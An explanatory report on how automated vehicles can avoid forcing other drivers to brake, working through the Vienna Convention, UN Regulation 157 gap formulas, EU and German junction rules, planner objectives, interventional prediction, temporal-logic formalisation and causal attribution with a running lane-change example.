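# Teaching automated vehicles not to force other drivers to brake

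## The rule against making others brake, and what a machine needs to follow it

The *Convention on Road Traffic*, drawn up in Vienna in 1968, commits its members to keep their domestic rules of the road in line with a common set. Under Article 1(aa), a driver who must "give way" must not continue or resume an advance or manoeuvre if doing so "might compel" other drivers to change the speed or direction of their vehicles "abruptly". Driving instructors teach much the same rule more simply, telling learners not to make other people brake or swerve.

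An automated vehicle is one that software drives for all or part of a journey. The treaty text in force since July 2022, reproduced in the Dutch government's legal database (Overheid.nl, 2022), defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes responding to events in traffic and planning and signalling manoeuvres. The amendment also added Article 34 bis, reproduced in a British government paper, *MS 5.2021 Proposal Amendment 1968 Convention Road Traffic* (2021). Under this article, such a system satisfies the old requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, provided, among other things, that it complies with domestic technical regulations. Engineers therefore have to turn a rule written for people into one a computer can apply.

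### What a learner adds to the definition

Article 1(aa) does not specify how likely "might" is, what counts as compelling somebody, or how sudden a change must be to count as "abruptly". British learners get some guidance on this. Under the official syllabus, *Observation, signalling and planning (skills 8 to 13)*, they should know not to cause another road user to slow down or change course when that road user has priority, the legal right to go first. This is stricter than the treaty because it omits "abruptly". The government's *Top 10 reasons for failing the driving test in Great Britain* includes the example of a candidate on a dual carriageway who checks the mirrors but still changes lanes, causing a vehicle approaching in the new lane to slow down.

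How bad it is to make another driver brake depends on how much that driver had to do. DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, the handbook for Britain's driving examiners, gives the example of a candidate who looks before emerging from a junction but misjudges the distance of an approaching vehicle, causing it to slow. This is a "driving fault" if safety was never compromised, and a candidate fails after sixteen of them. If a misjudgement makes the other driver brake heavily, as in the guide's example of a candidate crossing to the right-hand side of the road, it is a serious fault, and one serious fault is enough to fail. Candidates can't pass by always waiting, because stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to proceed is also a serious fault.

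Drivers learn the rest through practice, much of it from other drivers. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of the field, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that when someone wants to change lanes in congested traffic, the law forbids a collision but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to make a gap. Drivers rely instead on informal norms, which they absorb over years without having to state them. A designer has to put something definite in the software, even if only a choice of training data.

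### A lane change and four questions

The own car is the automated vehicle whose decisions are being designed, usually called the ego vehicle in research papers. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and must move into the next lane to follow its route. Another car is 30 m behind in that lane, travelling at 31 m/s (about 112 km/h), so the gap closes at 6 m/s. If the own car moves over now and neither car changes speed, they will collide after 30/6 = 5 seconds. This is the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or path.

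The driver already in the lane has priority at first, because Article 14(1) of the Convention obliges anyone moving sideways to make sure beforehand that the move will not endanger road users behind. Once the car changing lanes is established in the new lane, Article 13(3) requires the driver behind to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the car in front suddenly slows. Responsibility therefore shifts from one driver to the other within a few seconds, but the Convention does not specify exactly when.

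In this field, an intention is what another road user is trying to do, such as yield or turn, as far as one can infer it from behaviour. The driver at 31 m/s may be about to take the next exit, may have seen the automated car's indicator and be ready to ease off, or may not be thinking of slowing. A single snapshot of positions and speeds would be the same in all three cases.

It can be hard to tell whether the own car caused another driver to brake. Suppose the own car changes lanes and the other car slows, but a queue is forming further up the road. The driver might have slowed anyway. Attributing the braking to the own car requires a counterfactual baseline, an alternative course of events to compare with what happened. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses the simplest baseline. It predicts what the other driver would do if the own car were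 absent, then attributes every difference to the own car. The baseline could equally be the own car staying in its lane, and definitions of causation disagree about such choices.

How much braking is too much? Here some arithmetic helps. If the own car holds 25 m/s, the steady deceleration the driver behind needs is

a = v² / (2 × (d − v·t − g))

where v is the closing speed (6 m/s), d the gap at the start (30 m), t the driver's reaction time and g the gap that remains when the speeds match. Assume a reaction time of one second. To avoid contact and nothing more, the driver needs 0.75 m/s², roughly what comes from lifting off the accelerator. To keep 10 m the figure is 1.3 m/s². To keep 20 m, which is still less than a second's travel at that speed, it is 4.5 m/s², and loose objects slide off the seats. So the same lane change is trivial or rude depending on how close the other driver is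 willing to get, which the own car's sensors cannot measure.

The automated car can also wait, or speed up first to reduce the difference in speed. If it waits, the other car draws level after five seconds and has fully passed in just under seven, allowing 10 m for the lengths of the two cars.

### From sensors to steering

The most common order of work in modular driving systems is perception, prediction, planning and control, according to *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planning method from the engineering company Bosch and two German universities. The whole function, from what the car perceives to what it does next, is called its driving policy. Some developers train a single network instead, which still has to do all four jobs.

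Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's account of its own robotaxi software, describes a component that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time into objects and their attributes. In the lane change, perception supplies the 30 m and the 31 m/s, and small errors matter. If the other car is actually travelling at 33 m/s, the braking its driver needs just to avoid contact nearly doubles, from 0.75 to 1.45 m/s².

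Prediction estimates where other road users will go. A marginal prediction forecasts another road user's movement without taking the own car's plan into account. In the example, it has the other car continuing at 31 m/s through the spot where the own car wants to be. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner using such forecasts assumes nobody will react, so it drives too cautiously and, in the extreme case, freezes. A conditional prediction is a forecast given that the own car is observed to take a certain path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A planner that expects no reaction is polite as a side effect, because it accepts only gaps that require nothing of other drivers. A planner that can foresee another driver's braking can avoid causing it, but can also plan on the other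 driver braking.

The planner is the part of the system that compares possible movements of its own car and picks one. INTERACT starts from a small set of candidate paths, each with a target speed, such as an early or a late move into the neighbouring lane. For each candidate, the system predicts once how the surrounding drivers would respond. It then adjusts the candidate in small steps while keeping that prediction fixed, and executes the plan with the best final score. The method assumes that other drivers respond to the broad manoeuvre and hardly at all to its fine details.

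Control converts the chosen plan into steering, acceleration and braking, and a considerate plan depends on it. Suppose the plan is for the automated car to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds and enter the lane at 28 m/s. The gap is then 21 m, and the driver behind, after the same one-second reaction, needs to brake at 0.25 m/s² to avoid contact. If the car manages just 1 m/s² and enters at 27 m/s, the driver behind needs to brake at 0.5 m/s².

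### Objectives and constraints

A planner needs some way of ranking plans. An objective is the quantity that a policy is trained or computed to maximise (a reward) or minimise (a cost). Stripped of its indices, the one in INTERACT is

J(plan) = S(plan, predicted reactions) − λ × (average distance from the original candidate)

S scores things like progress, comfort and keeping clear of others. The second term keeps the plan close to the candidate for which the prediction was made, and λ sets how strongly. An objective allows any of its terms to be traded against the others at some rate. For example, the penalty for a lane change might be one point per second of delay plus w points for each m/s² of braking by the other driver. Waiting then has a penalty of nearly 7 points. Moving over now, in front of a driver who keeps a 10 m gap, has a penalty of 1.3w, so the automated car goes unless w is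 above about 5. If the driver keeps a 20 m gap, it goes unless w is above about 1.5. The car's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from the value of w alone.

A constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy whatever its other merits. For example, no plan may require a driver with priority to brake harder than 2 m/s², however much time it would save. The constraint has its own weakness, because it applies to a forecast. The forecast can't establish whether this driver will keep 10 m or 20 m, so the designer must also set the probability of a breach at which a plan is rejected. This puts a number on the word "might" in Article 1(aa).

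Real systems tend to use both. Waymo's vehicles have a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories their generative model produces. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, likewise recommend enforcing constraints separately from the model that predicts consequences. This separation makes the constraint easier to inspect but does not improve the forecast it relies on.

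### Observing and intervening

Conditional prediction can overestimate how readily other drivers will yield, which matters directly for cutting in. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows this with two simulated cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the robot would ordinarily yield. Instead, it accelerates hard, at 5 m/s², up to 10 m/s. The conditional prediction is that the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carried out this plan in simulation, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise began to slow much later than predicted.

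This happens because, in data from ordinary drivers, the slower car mostly accelerates like that when the other is already giving way. The acceleration is therefore good evidence of yielding, even though it didn't cause it. Tang and colleagues say the conditional forecast describes a human who knows the robot's plan in advance. The planner needs an interventional prediction, which forecasts how another driver will move if the planner's own car is *made* to take a certain path, regardless of what would normally have led it there. In causal notation, p(human | robot's path) becomes p(human | do(robot's path)).

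The same mistake can occur with lane changes. Recordings of drivers who pulled out 30 m ahead of a faster car may well include many who did so because the other driver had already eased off. A model trained on them will predict a gentle reaction even when the other driver has not eased off. Measuring accuracy on recorded traffic does not reveal the error, because the recordings follow the same conditional pattern and the conditional model therefore scores better. Tang and colleagues propose checking instead that the own car's later movements do not affect the forecast of what others do earlier. INTERACT passes this check by design, because its predictor works out each driver's next move only from what has happened so far and overwrites the own car's moves as it goes. Distelzweig and colleagues call this conditioning, but in effect it is an intervention inside the model. Its forecasts could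 still be wrong because of shared causes missing from the training data.

### Two simple objectives that fail

Penalising an automated car whenever a nearby car brakes would blame it for braking it didn't cause. At a red light, for example, all the cars around it brake because of the light. The light is a confounder, a common cause that makes two drivers' actions coincide. Wang and colleagues give the example of two drivers at a signalled junction, where one goes on green while the other waits on red and neither influences the other. A policy trained on this penalty would learn to hang back from junctions and queues, holding up whoever is behind. The penalty would also miss some of the braking the car did cause. Ma and colleagues note that a mildly assertive merge can avoid collisions and still trigger a cascade of braking downstream, by which time the automated car may be well out of range.

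The other shortcut is to penalise only collisions. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a simulated car with a "selfish" objective merges into a small gap, and the human driver has to brake. The manoeuvre would incur no penalty under this rule, even though it was safe only because the other driver braked.

Scoring systems in use are more elaborate but can also miss braking that the own car forces on others. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the scoring of nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded driving. NuPlan's creators call this scoring an initial, hand-tuned proposal. It covers at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits, time to collision and comfort. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) specifies that comfort concerns only the own car's accelerations and turning. Under the nuPlan-style classification in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a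 car hit from behind is at fault only if it is changing lanes at the time. In the example, an own car that completes its move in four seconds is driving straight when contact comes at five, so the collision counts as the fault of the driver it cut off. The time-to-collision term should catch a case this extreme, but if the other driver brakes hard but early, the score may not drop at all.

*Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark partly in response to this habit of scoring only the automated car. In one of its tasks, a leading car slows sharply, and the benchmark measures the speed lost across all the vehicles. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* adds a courtesy term to the automated car's objective, which penalizes it for inconveniencing or disturbing another driver. As the weight on that term rose, the simulated car left a larger gap, until the human driver could maintain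 speed. Those tests ran at under 1 m/s, far below highway speeds such as 31 m/s.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Legal texts can establish who has priority and occasionally specify how much braking is acceptable. Formal theory can define precisely when the automated vehicle has caused that braking. Traffic recordings show how drivers behaved after someone moved in front of them, but not what the same drivers would have done otherwise. A simulator can run both cases, but its drivers react as their programmers assumed they would. Training a policy on human driving and human judgements tests whether it can learn the norm without anyone writing it down, though it may also learn bad habits. Experiments and surveys can measure how much braking people mind. Only vehicles in service show what happens among drivers who never agreed to take part in a test.

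## What traffic law demands, in words and in numbers

The British and German rules against making other drivers brake differ slightly, and neither contains a number. Rule 133 of the UK's *Highway Code* tells drivers to check, before changing lanes, that they will not force another road user to change course or speed. Section 1(2) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO), applies to all behaviour on the road and forbids harming or endangering others, or hindering or annoying them more than the circumstances make unavoidable. The British wording makes no exception for necessity. Under the German wording, a driver whose lane is about to end has a better excuse for slowing someone down than one who merely wants to overtake.

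The rules for approving vehicles contain numbers. In much of the world, an authority must certify that a car model meets technical requirements before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets these requirements for automated lane keeping systems. Drivers can activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original regulation limited the systems to 60 km/h. The version that entered into force in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and has detailed rules for changing lanes.

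### How Regulation 157 grades braking

Paragraph 5.2.6.7.1 allows the system to begin a lane-change procedure only if an approaching vehicle in the target lane "is not forced to unreasonably decelerate". Under paragraph 5.2.6.7.2.1, the automated car "shall aim not to make" the approaching vehicle decelerate at all, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent, as when overtaking. If traffic makes some braking necessary and no more specific traffic rule applies, the same paragraph limits the deceleration the car may cause to 3.0 m/s².

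So the aim is close to the *Highway Code*, the exception for necessity is close to the StVO, and the limit serves the same purpose as "abruptly" in the Vienna Convention. Only the limit is easy to test. Germany objected to similar wording in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a working draft of the EU's own rules with comments from governments and industry in the margins. The draft required a vehicle to "aim" to resume stable motion after an evasive manoeuvre, and Germany commented that aiming is not a verifiable requirement.

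The standard loosens as the automated car's situation gets worse. If its driver ignores a request to take over, or something serious breaks, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in as safe a place as possible. For lane changes during that manoeuvre, the limit on how hard it may make another vehicle brake rises to 3.7 m/s², and the car need only "aim" not to exceed it. In an emergency swerve to avoid a collision, it must not force a vehicle in the other lane to "unmanageably" decelerate, but the rule gives no figure.

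Regulation 157 classes any braking by the automated car itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The car is allowed to make another driver brake at up to 3.0 m/s², which is well below that threshold but several times the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator.

### Calculating the gap

The limit is a condition on distance as well as on braking. Timing starts when the edge of the automated car's front tyre crosses the lane marking. The approaching driver is assumed to carry on at the same speed for B seconds, then brake at A m/s², and must never end up closer than the distance the automated car travels in C seconds. If both cars otherwise hold their speeds, this gives

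required gap = v × B + v² / (2 × A) + u × C

where v is the closing speed and u is the automated car's own speed. For an ordinary lane change A is 3.0 and C is 1.0. B is 0.4 if the automated car could detect the full width of the approaching vehicle during at least one second of sideways movement before crossing the marking. Otherwise B is 1.4.

The two values differ by the one second in which the car visibly drifts towards the line. A driver who has watched it drift for that second gets another 0.4 seconds to react, while a driver who could not have seen it gets the full 1.4, so the total reaction time is the same. The Commission draft contains nearly the same rule but states the condition the other way round, in terms of whether the movement was in principle visible to the vehicle behind.

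In the running example, the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and the other car is 30 m behind at 31 m/s. The required gap is 6 × 0.4 + 36/6 + 25 × 1 = 33.4 m, so the automated car has to wait. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases in the regulation.

| Lane change at 25 m/s, other car at 31 m/s | Reaction | Braking | Final gap | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, drift visible for 1 s | 2.4 m | 6.0 m | 25.0 m | 33.4 m |
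| Ordinary, drift not visible | 8.4 m | 6.0 m | 25.0 m | 39.4 m |
| Minimal-risk, drift visible for 1 s | 2.4 m | 4.9 m | 25.0 m | 32.3 m |
| Minimal-risk, into a slower lane or the hard shoulder | 2.4 m | 4.9 m | 12.5 m | 19.8 m |
| The same, after 3 s of indicating | 0 m | 4.9 m | 12.5 m | 17.4 m |

Most of the required distance in the example is the final one-second gap, and braking accounts for only 6 m. If the regulation allowed the other driver to brake twice as hard, at 6 m/s², the required gap would still be 30.4 m and the automated car would still have to wait. To keep the one-second gap from a start of 30 m, the other driver would have to brake at about 6.9 m/s², which counts as emergency braking under the regulation. To avoid a collision without keeping that gap, the driver would need to brake at only about 0.65 m/s².

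Commenters disagreed in the margins of the Commission draft about how long the final gap should be. The draft set it at one second, which also applied when the following vehicle was no faster than the automated car. The Japanese manufacturers' association thought this was too long and wanted the gap to vary with speed. Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, asked why it was only one second when the figure in traffic law is two. Two seconds would raise the requirement in the example from 33.4 m to 58.4 m.

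The rule also forbids moving over after first speeding up to 28 m/s, even though that plan looks considerate. The gap would be 21 m, but the required distance is 1.2 + 1.5 + 28 = 30.7 m. Speeding up barely helps at these speeds because it reduces the braking term but increases the required final gap.

The braking term matters far more at higher closing speeds because it grows with the square of v. Regulation 157 applies this even when the sensors detect no approaching vehicle. The system must then assume that one is just beyond their actual rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This is one of the few provisions in the regulation that explicitly account for another driver's bad driving. Under this assumption, a car doing 25 m/s on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit would need a rearward sensor range of about 96 m to change lanes.

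A car can also force braking by slowing down after it has moved over. The regulation therefore limits the automated car's deceleration to 2 m/s² during a lane change into a regular traffic lane, unless it has to avoid an imminent collision or reach a stopping place. The system must account for this slowing when it assesses the gap. If the vehicle behind has too little headway after the lane change, the car may not brake harder for at least two seconds, with similar exceptions. In ordinary following, when another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must restore its distance without harsh braking, using strategies that aim to address "string instability", in which each following vehicle amplifies the speed changes of the one in front.

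Manufacturers must build an automated car to handle much closer cut-ins than it may make itself. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead at a steady speed, after visibly moving sideways for 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in m/s. At 6 m/s that is 0.85 seconds, or about 5 m. When the automated car changes lanes itself at the same closing speed, it has to leave 33.4 m, or 5.6 seconds. The shorter figure is a test of whether a car with good brakes can avoid a crash, so it doesn't set how much room human drivers should leave.

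### What the car still has to infer about other drivers

The gap calculation does not use the approaching driver's intentions. Other parts of Regulation 157 do require some inference, mainly about vehicles that might enter the same space. The automated car may start crossing the line only when it expects the relevant part of the target lane to stay unoccupied throughout the manoeuvre. It has to assess whether a vehicle two lanes over might be about to move into the same gap, using cues such as that vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic.

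Where the system can't read another vehicle's indicator, the regulation forbids the car to begin crossing while there is a vehicle in that area, unless it can tell that the vehicle's movement will not conflict with its own. An approaching vehicle in the lane beyond the target lane then counts as already being in the target lane. The automated car misses some opportunities to cross as a result, but nobody has to rely on a guess about an indicator hidden behind a lorry.

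The regulation also lets the system start the lane-change procedure when sufficient space is "expected to become available shortly". The procedure begins with the indicator, before the car drifts towards the line, so a car in dense traffic might signal and wait for somebody to make room. The whole procedure must be predictable and manageable for others, and the car may abandon a manoeuvre partway and steer back if traffic allows. The regulation does not specify what evidence the system needs to expect that space will appear. A forecast that another driver will yield could be enough, or the system could need to observe that the driver has already begun to slow.

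### Junctions

Lane keeping systems never turn across oncoming traffic, so Regulation 157 is of little use for junctions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that need no driver and carry passengers or goods within a defined area or along a defined route, as well as automated parking. It refers to the UN rules for lane changes and applies the same parameters to joining a motorway. For turning and crossing, it sets its own limits, expressed as a minimum time to collision.

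Point 1.3.2 deals with turning into a road where other traffic has priority. That traffic "should not have to decelerate". But as in the UN text, a numerical floor follows the aspiration. The regulation assumes a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² for the approaching vehicle and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The 2021 draft used the same two values in the formula

minimum time to collision = (own speed + approaching speed) / (2 × 3) + 1.5

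Adding the speeds of two vehicles going the same way makes sense if both might brake to a stop, even though only the difference between their speeds closes the gap. Their stopping distances at 3 m/s² differ by (a² − e²)/6, where a is the approaching car's speed and e the automated car's. Dividing by the closing speed, a − e, leaves (a + e)/6. On this reading, the approaching driver has 1.5 seconds to react and can then follow the automated car to a standstill without hitting it, provided both brake together.

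If the automated car turns into the road at 5 m/s while another driver approaches at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the minimum is 4.7 seconds, or 42 m at that closing speed. Applied to the motorway example, the same formula would require 65 m instead of 33.4 m. Both rules assume that the other driver brakes at 3 m/s², but the motorway rule leaves enough room for that driver to settle in behind a moving car, while the turning rule in effect leaves enough for both to stop.

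Point 1.3.3 covers crossing the path of a vehicle that has priority, for instance when turning across oncoming traffic. Its draft formula is simpler, dividing the vehicle's speed by 6 and adding 1.5 seconds. For a car at 14 m/s, this gives 3.8 seconds, or 54 m, which is exactly the distance that car needs to react and stop. If traffic density justifies it, the automated car may make an oncoming driver slow down, but it has to leave enough room for that driver to stop before the crossing point.

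Several commenters on the draft criticized these rules. CITA, which represents vehicle inspection bodies, doubted that many European junctions allow a view of traffic four seconds away, and noted that the sensors would have to detect traffic far to the side. On a rural road with traffic at 25 m/s, the crossing formula gives 5.7 seconds, or 142 m. ACEA, the European car manufacturers' association, warned that fixed values could disrupt traffic and suggested treating them as guidance. Germany objected that an automated car can control the time to collision when it sets off, but not completely once it is moving, because the other driver can speed up.

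The adopted regulation still requires that the time "never falls below" the threshold, so Germany's point stands. But it gives manufacturers some of the flexibility ACEA wanted by letting them depart from the default parameters if they document their assumptions, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and support this with data from vehicles in service.

Germany had also set a national figure. Its 2022 regulation on vehicles with autonomous driving functions requires them not to endanger or hinder others who have priority (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022). The term "hindering" (*Behinderung*) comes from the StVO, but the regulation omits the StVO's exception for unavoidable hindrance. It also requires a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver at 14 m/s who is three seconds away has to brake at 4.7 m/s² to stop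 in time. At 9 m/s (32 km/h), the required braking is 3 m/s², the same as in the EU rule. A fixed time is easier to check, but other drivers may have to brake harder as traffic gets faster. Manufacturers may deviate from the German figure too, if they give reasons and document a safety assessment.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules in March 2026. It replaced the diagram of turning and crossing distances but left the limits unchanged. Its main addition is a set of requirements for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. These include tests in which a person or machine has priority and takes it. In one, the tester drives another vehicle past just as the automated car would be pulling out of its space. In another, the two vehicles reach a junction or merging area at about the same time. The approval authority sets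 the pass criteria. Such tests can show whether a car gives way, but only to a driver who has been told to keep going.

### The global rules of 2026

The newest international rules move away from numerical limits. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two instruments for automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) covers similar subjects under a separate agreement, which includes countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

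UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules require driving that matches or exceeds a competent human's, and expected them to take effect in about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, because the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

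The global regulation seems to have no counterpart to the gap formula. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, the draft's performance requirements are qualitative, and none are objective and quantitative. One requirement is that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Compliance therefore depends on what counts as causing a collision. A court can decide that after a crash, but a planner has to determine beforehand which of its options would count.

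Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 covers unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises changes the UK proposed in April 2026 to the draft guidance on this paragraph. The UK wanted to change the phrase "prevent normal interaction" to "allow normal interaction", and to acknowledge that such interaction "may technically require" other road users to adapt. The examples are using a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic. In each case someone behind has to change speed, though the automated car has done nothing wrong.

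This correction is sensible, because an automated car could hardly drive in traffic if every speed change it caused were a breach. The UK's wording separates causing a reaction from driving badly, but the distinction depends on what counts as "normal". What is normal on a slip road in Naples may not be normal in Norwich, and it may change as automated cars become a larger part of the traffic. A manufacturer could try to establish it from recordings of human drivers, but the standard would then include any bad driving that is common and goes unpunished.

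The guidance is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says that the working party sent a revised version to the November 2026 session of the UN forum for consideration, with possible adoption in March 2027. Work on amending the regulations has also begun. Documents from October 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs include a British list of requirements in Regulation 185 that lack specific provisions for assessing them. Japan wants the group to consider the needs of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The reasons for such a model's actions are hard to determine, so a rule about what a vehicle causes is harder to apply.

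The European Commission tested which simple indicators might help to monitor safety in service, using an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The result gives some support to rules about distance, such as the final gap in Regulation 157. However, it is evidence about danger, and a driver can be seriously inconvenienced even when no crash is likely.

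### Writing the rules in logic

A planner or an automatic checker needs more than a number. It needs to know when a rule applies, for how long, and what excuses a breach. Temporal logic is a way of writing such conditions so that a computer can check them against a sequence of positions and speeds. The two-second rule on braking after a lane change, from paragraph 5.2.6.7.6 of Regulation 157, could be written

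G ( finished ∧ close → G[0, 2 s] ( ¬harder ∨ exempt ) )

G means "at every moment", and G[0, 2 s] means "at every moment in the next two seconds". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". The formula means that whenever the car has just finished a lane change and the vehicle behind is close, the car must not increase its braking for the next two seconds unless an exemption applies.

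Writing the formula's symbols is easier than defining its terms. "Exempt" has to cover avoiding an imminent collision, adapting to a new speed limit, keeping a following distance and reaching a stopping place. "Close" is harder to define, because the regulation refers only to a lack of "sufficient headway time" and gives no value. The programmer who writes the formula has to choose one, perhaps the one second used elsewhere. That choice would settle a question the lawmakers left open, and few lawyers will read the code that contains it.

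Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules in this way. Their safe-distance rule includes an exception that gives a car some time to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in front of it. Without this exception, the car behind would be counted as tailgating even though the other vehicle closed the gap. The rule therefore depends on which vehicle moved last, which a temporal formula can express but a simple distance limit can't.

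Translating a whole traffic code into temporal logic by hand is slow. In *TR2MTL* (2024), Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke used a large language model to draft the formulas from rules in ordinary English, with a person still involved. This saves labour on notation but does not supply the missing value for "close", and if the model filled the gap with a plausible value, the omission would be harder to spot.

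Some governments are interested in translating traffic law into a formal version themselves. FFG's *lex2vehicle Ergebnisbericht*, from a project supported by the Austrian research funding agency, proposes that public authorities issue traffic regulations in an unambiguous formal version for automated vehicles. This version could be used to test a vehicle's legal compliance at approval, and could eventually be sent to vehicles on the road. The report lists differences between countries' traffic laws as one difficulty. China has approached the problem through testing. A presentation to the UN working party, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2025), describes its method, which has 398 evaluation criteria across 12 core driving tasks and uses simulation, closed sites and public roads.

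With that many criteria, some will conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes one way to handle this, a ranked set of rules called a rulebook. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a path violates it, and the ranking specifies which rules take precedence. The ranking can leave some pairs of rules unordered. If "do not force hard braking" ranks above "do not delay", no saving of time can justify forcing another driver to brake hard.

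A strict ranking can leave a car stranded. Suppose the automated car has waited for a gap until its lane ran out and is now stationary, with traffic approaching at 31 m/s. Before allowing for any acceleration, the gap formula requires 173 m, the distance a driver at that speed needs to stop at 3 m/s². On a busy road, such a gap may not appear for a long time. Each refusal to merge followed the rules, but together they have made merging harder and more dangerous than it was at 25 m/s. A planner that looks further ahead might accept a slightly tight gap earlier, but a fixed limit applied moment by moment gives it no reason to.

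### An assumed driver in place of the real one

All the numerical limits above assume a hypothetical driver who reacts in a set time, brakes at up to about 3 m/s², and wants either a one-second gap or simply to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of fault in collisions, also relies on assumed reaction times and braking. These calculations leave out what the real driver intended and what that driver would have done otherwise.

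Two speeds and a distance are enough to apply the gap formula before the car moves. An inspector with the same data will get the same answer. If the driver behind later brakes for an unrelated reason, such as a red light, the result doesn't change. Measurement errors still matter. If the other car is actually travelling at 33 m/s, the required gap rises from 33.4 m to 38.9 m.

The invented driver also can't choose to slow down and let the automated car in. Suppose the real one, 30 m back at 31 m/s, sees the indicator and eases off at 1 m/s² to make room. After six seconds both cars are doing 25 m/s and are 12 m apart. The driver has plainly agreed to the lane change and probably wants it to happen soon. But Regulation 157 requires a gap of 25 m at that speed, even when the car behind is no longer approaching, so the automated car can't change lanes and the driver has braked for nothing, which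 the rule was meant to prevent.

The opposite error is to treat any braking below the limit as acceptable. Suppose the gap is 34 m and the only reason for changing lanes is to overtake. The calculation allows the move, so a planner that uses only the numerical limit will change lanes, even though keeping the one-second gap would require the other driver to brake at 2.7 m/s². Waiting about seven seconds would let that driver pass without braking. The regulation's wording favours waiting, since the car "shall aim" not to make others decelerate when the lane change isn't urgent.

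In a planner's terms, "shall not" is a constraint and "shall aim" is part of the objective. The law sets a value for the constraint but gives only a direction for the objective, with no weight, so it doesn't specify how many seconds of delay a car should accept to spare another driver from braking. Manufacturers have to choose that weight, so two cars with the same approval could behave quite differently towards the driver behind.

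## What counts as forcing a driver to brake

Judging whether an automated car made a real driver brake, and not just the assumed driver of Regulation 157, requires a counterfactual baseline. Courts use a simple one in the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that most recent definitions of causation build on the same idea, and that the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Some of the situations where it fails are common on the road.

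### A model of one lane change

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that compute each variable from its direct causes. A small one for the lane change has three arrows, each running from a cause to its effect:

automated car's lane change → driver's braking ← traffic ahead

driver's preferred gap → driver's braking

The equation for the braking could be

braking = max(m, q)

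where m is the braking the lane change calls for, given the gap this driver likes to keep, and q is the braking the traffic ahead calls for. The equation takes the larger value because a driver who brakes hard enough for the more urgent problem has dealt with the other one too.

Suppose a queue is forming, so that q is 2 m/s², and the automated car moves over, so that m is 3 m/s². The driver brakes at 3 m/s². The do-operator sets the lane change to "no", overriding whatever led the car to make it, and leaves the queue, the driver's habits and the equation unchanged. With no lane change, m is zero and the driver brakes at 2 m/s². The lane change therefore caused 1 m/s² of the original 3 m/s² of braking.

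Whether the automated car's lane change "made the driver brake" depends on whether the phrase means braking at all or braking harder than 2 m/s². The driver would have braked anyway, so the lane change is a but-for cause only of the harder braking. If a log recorded only whether the brake lights came on, the automated car would appear to have had no effect on the driver's braking.

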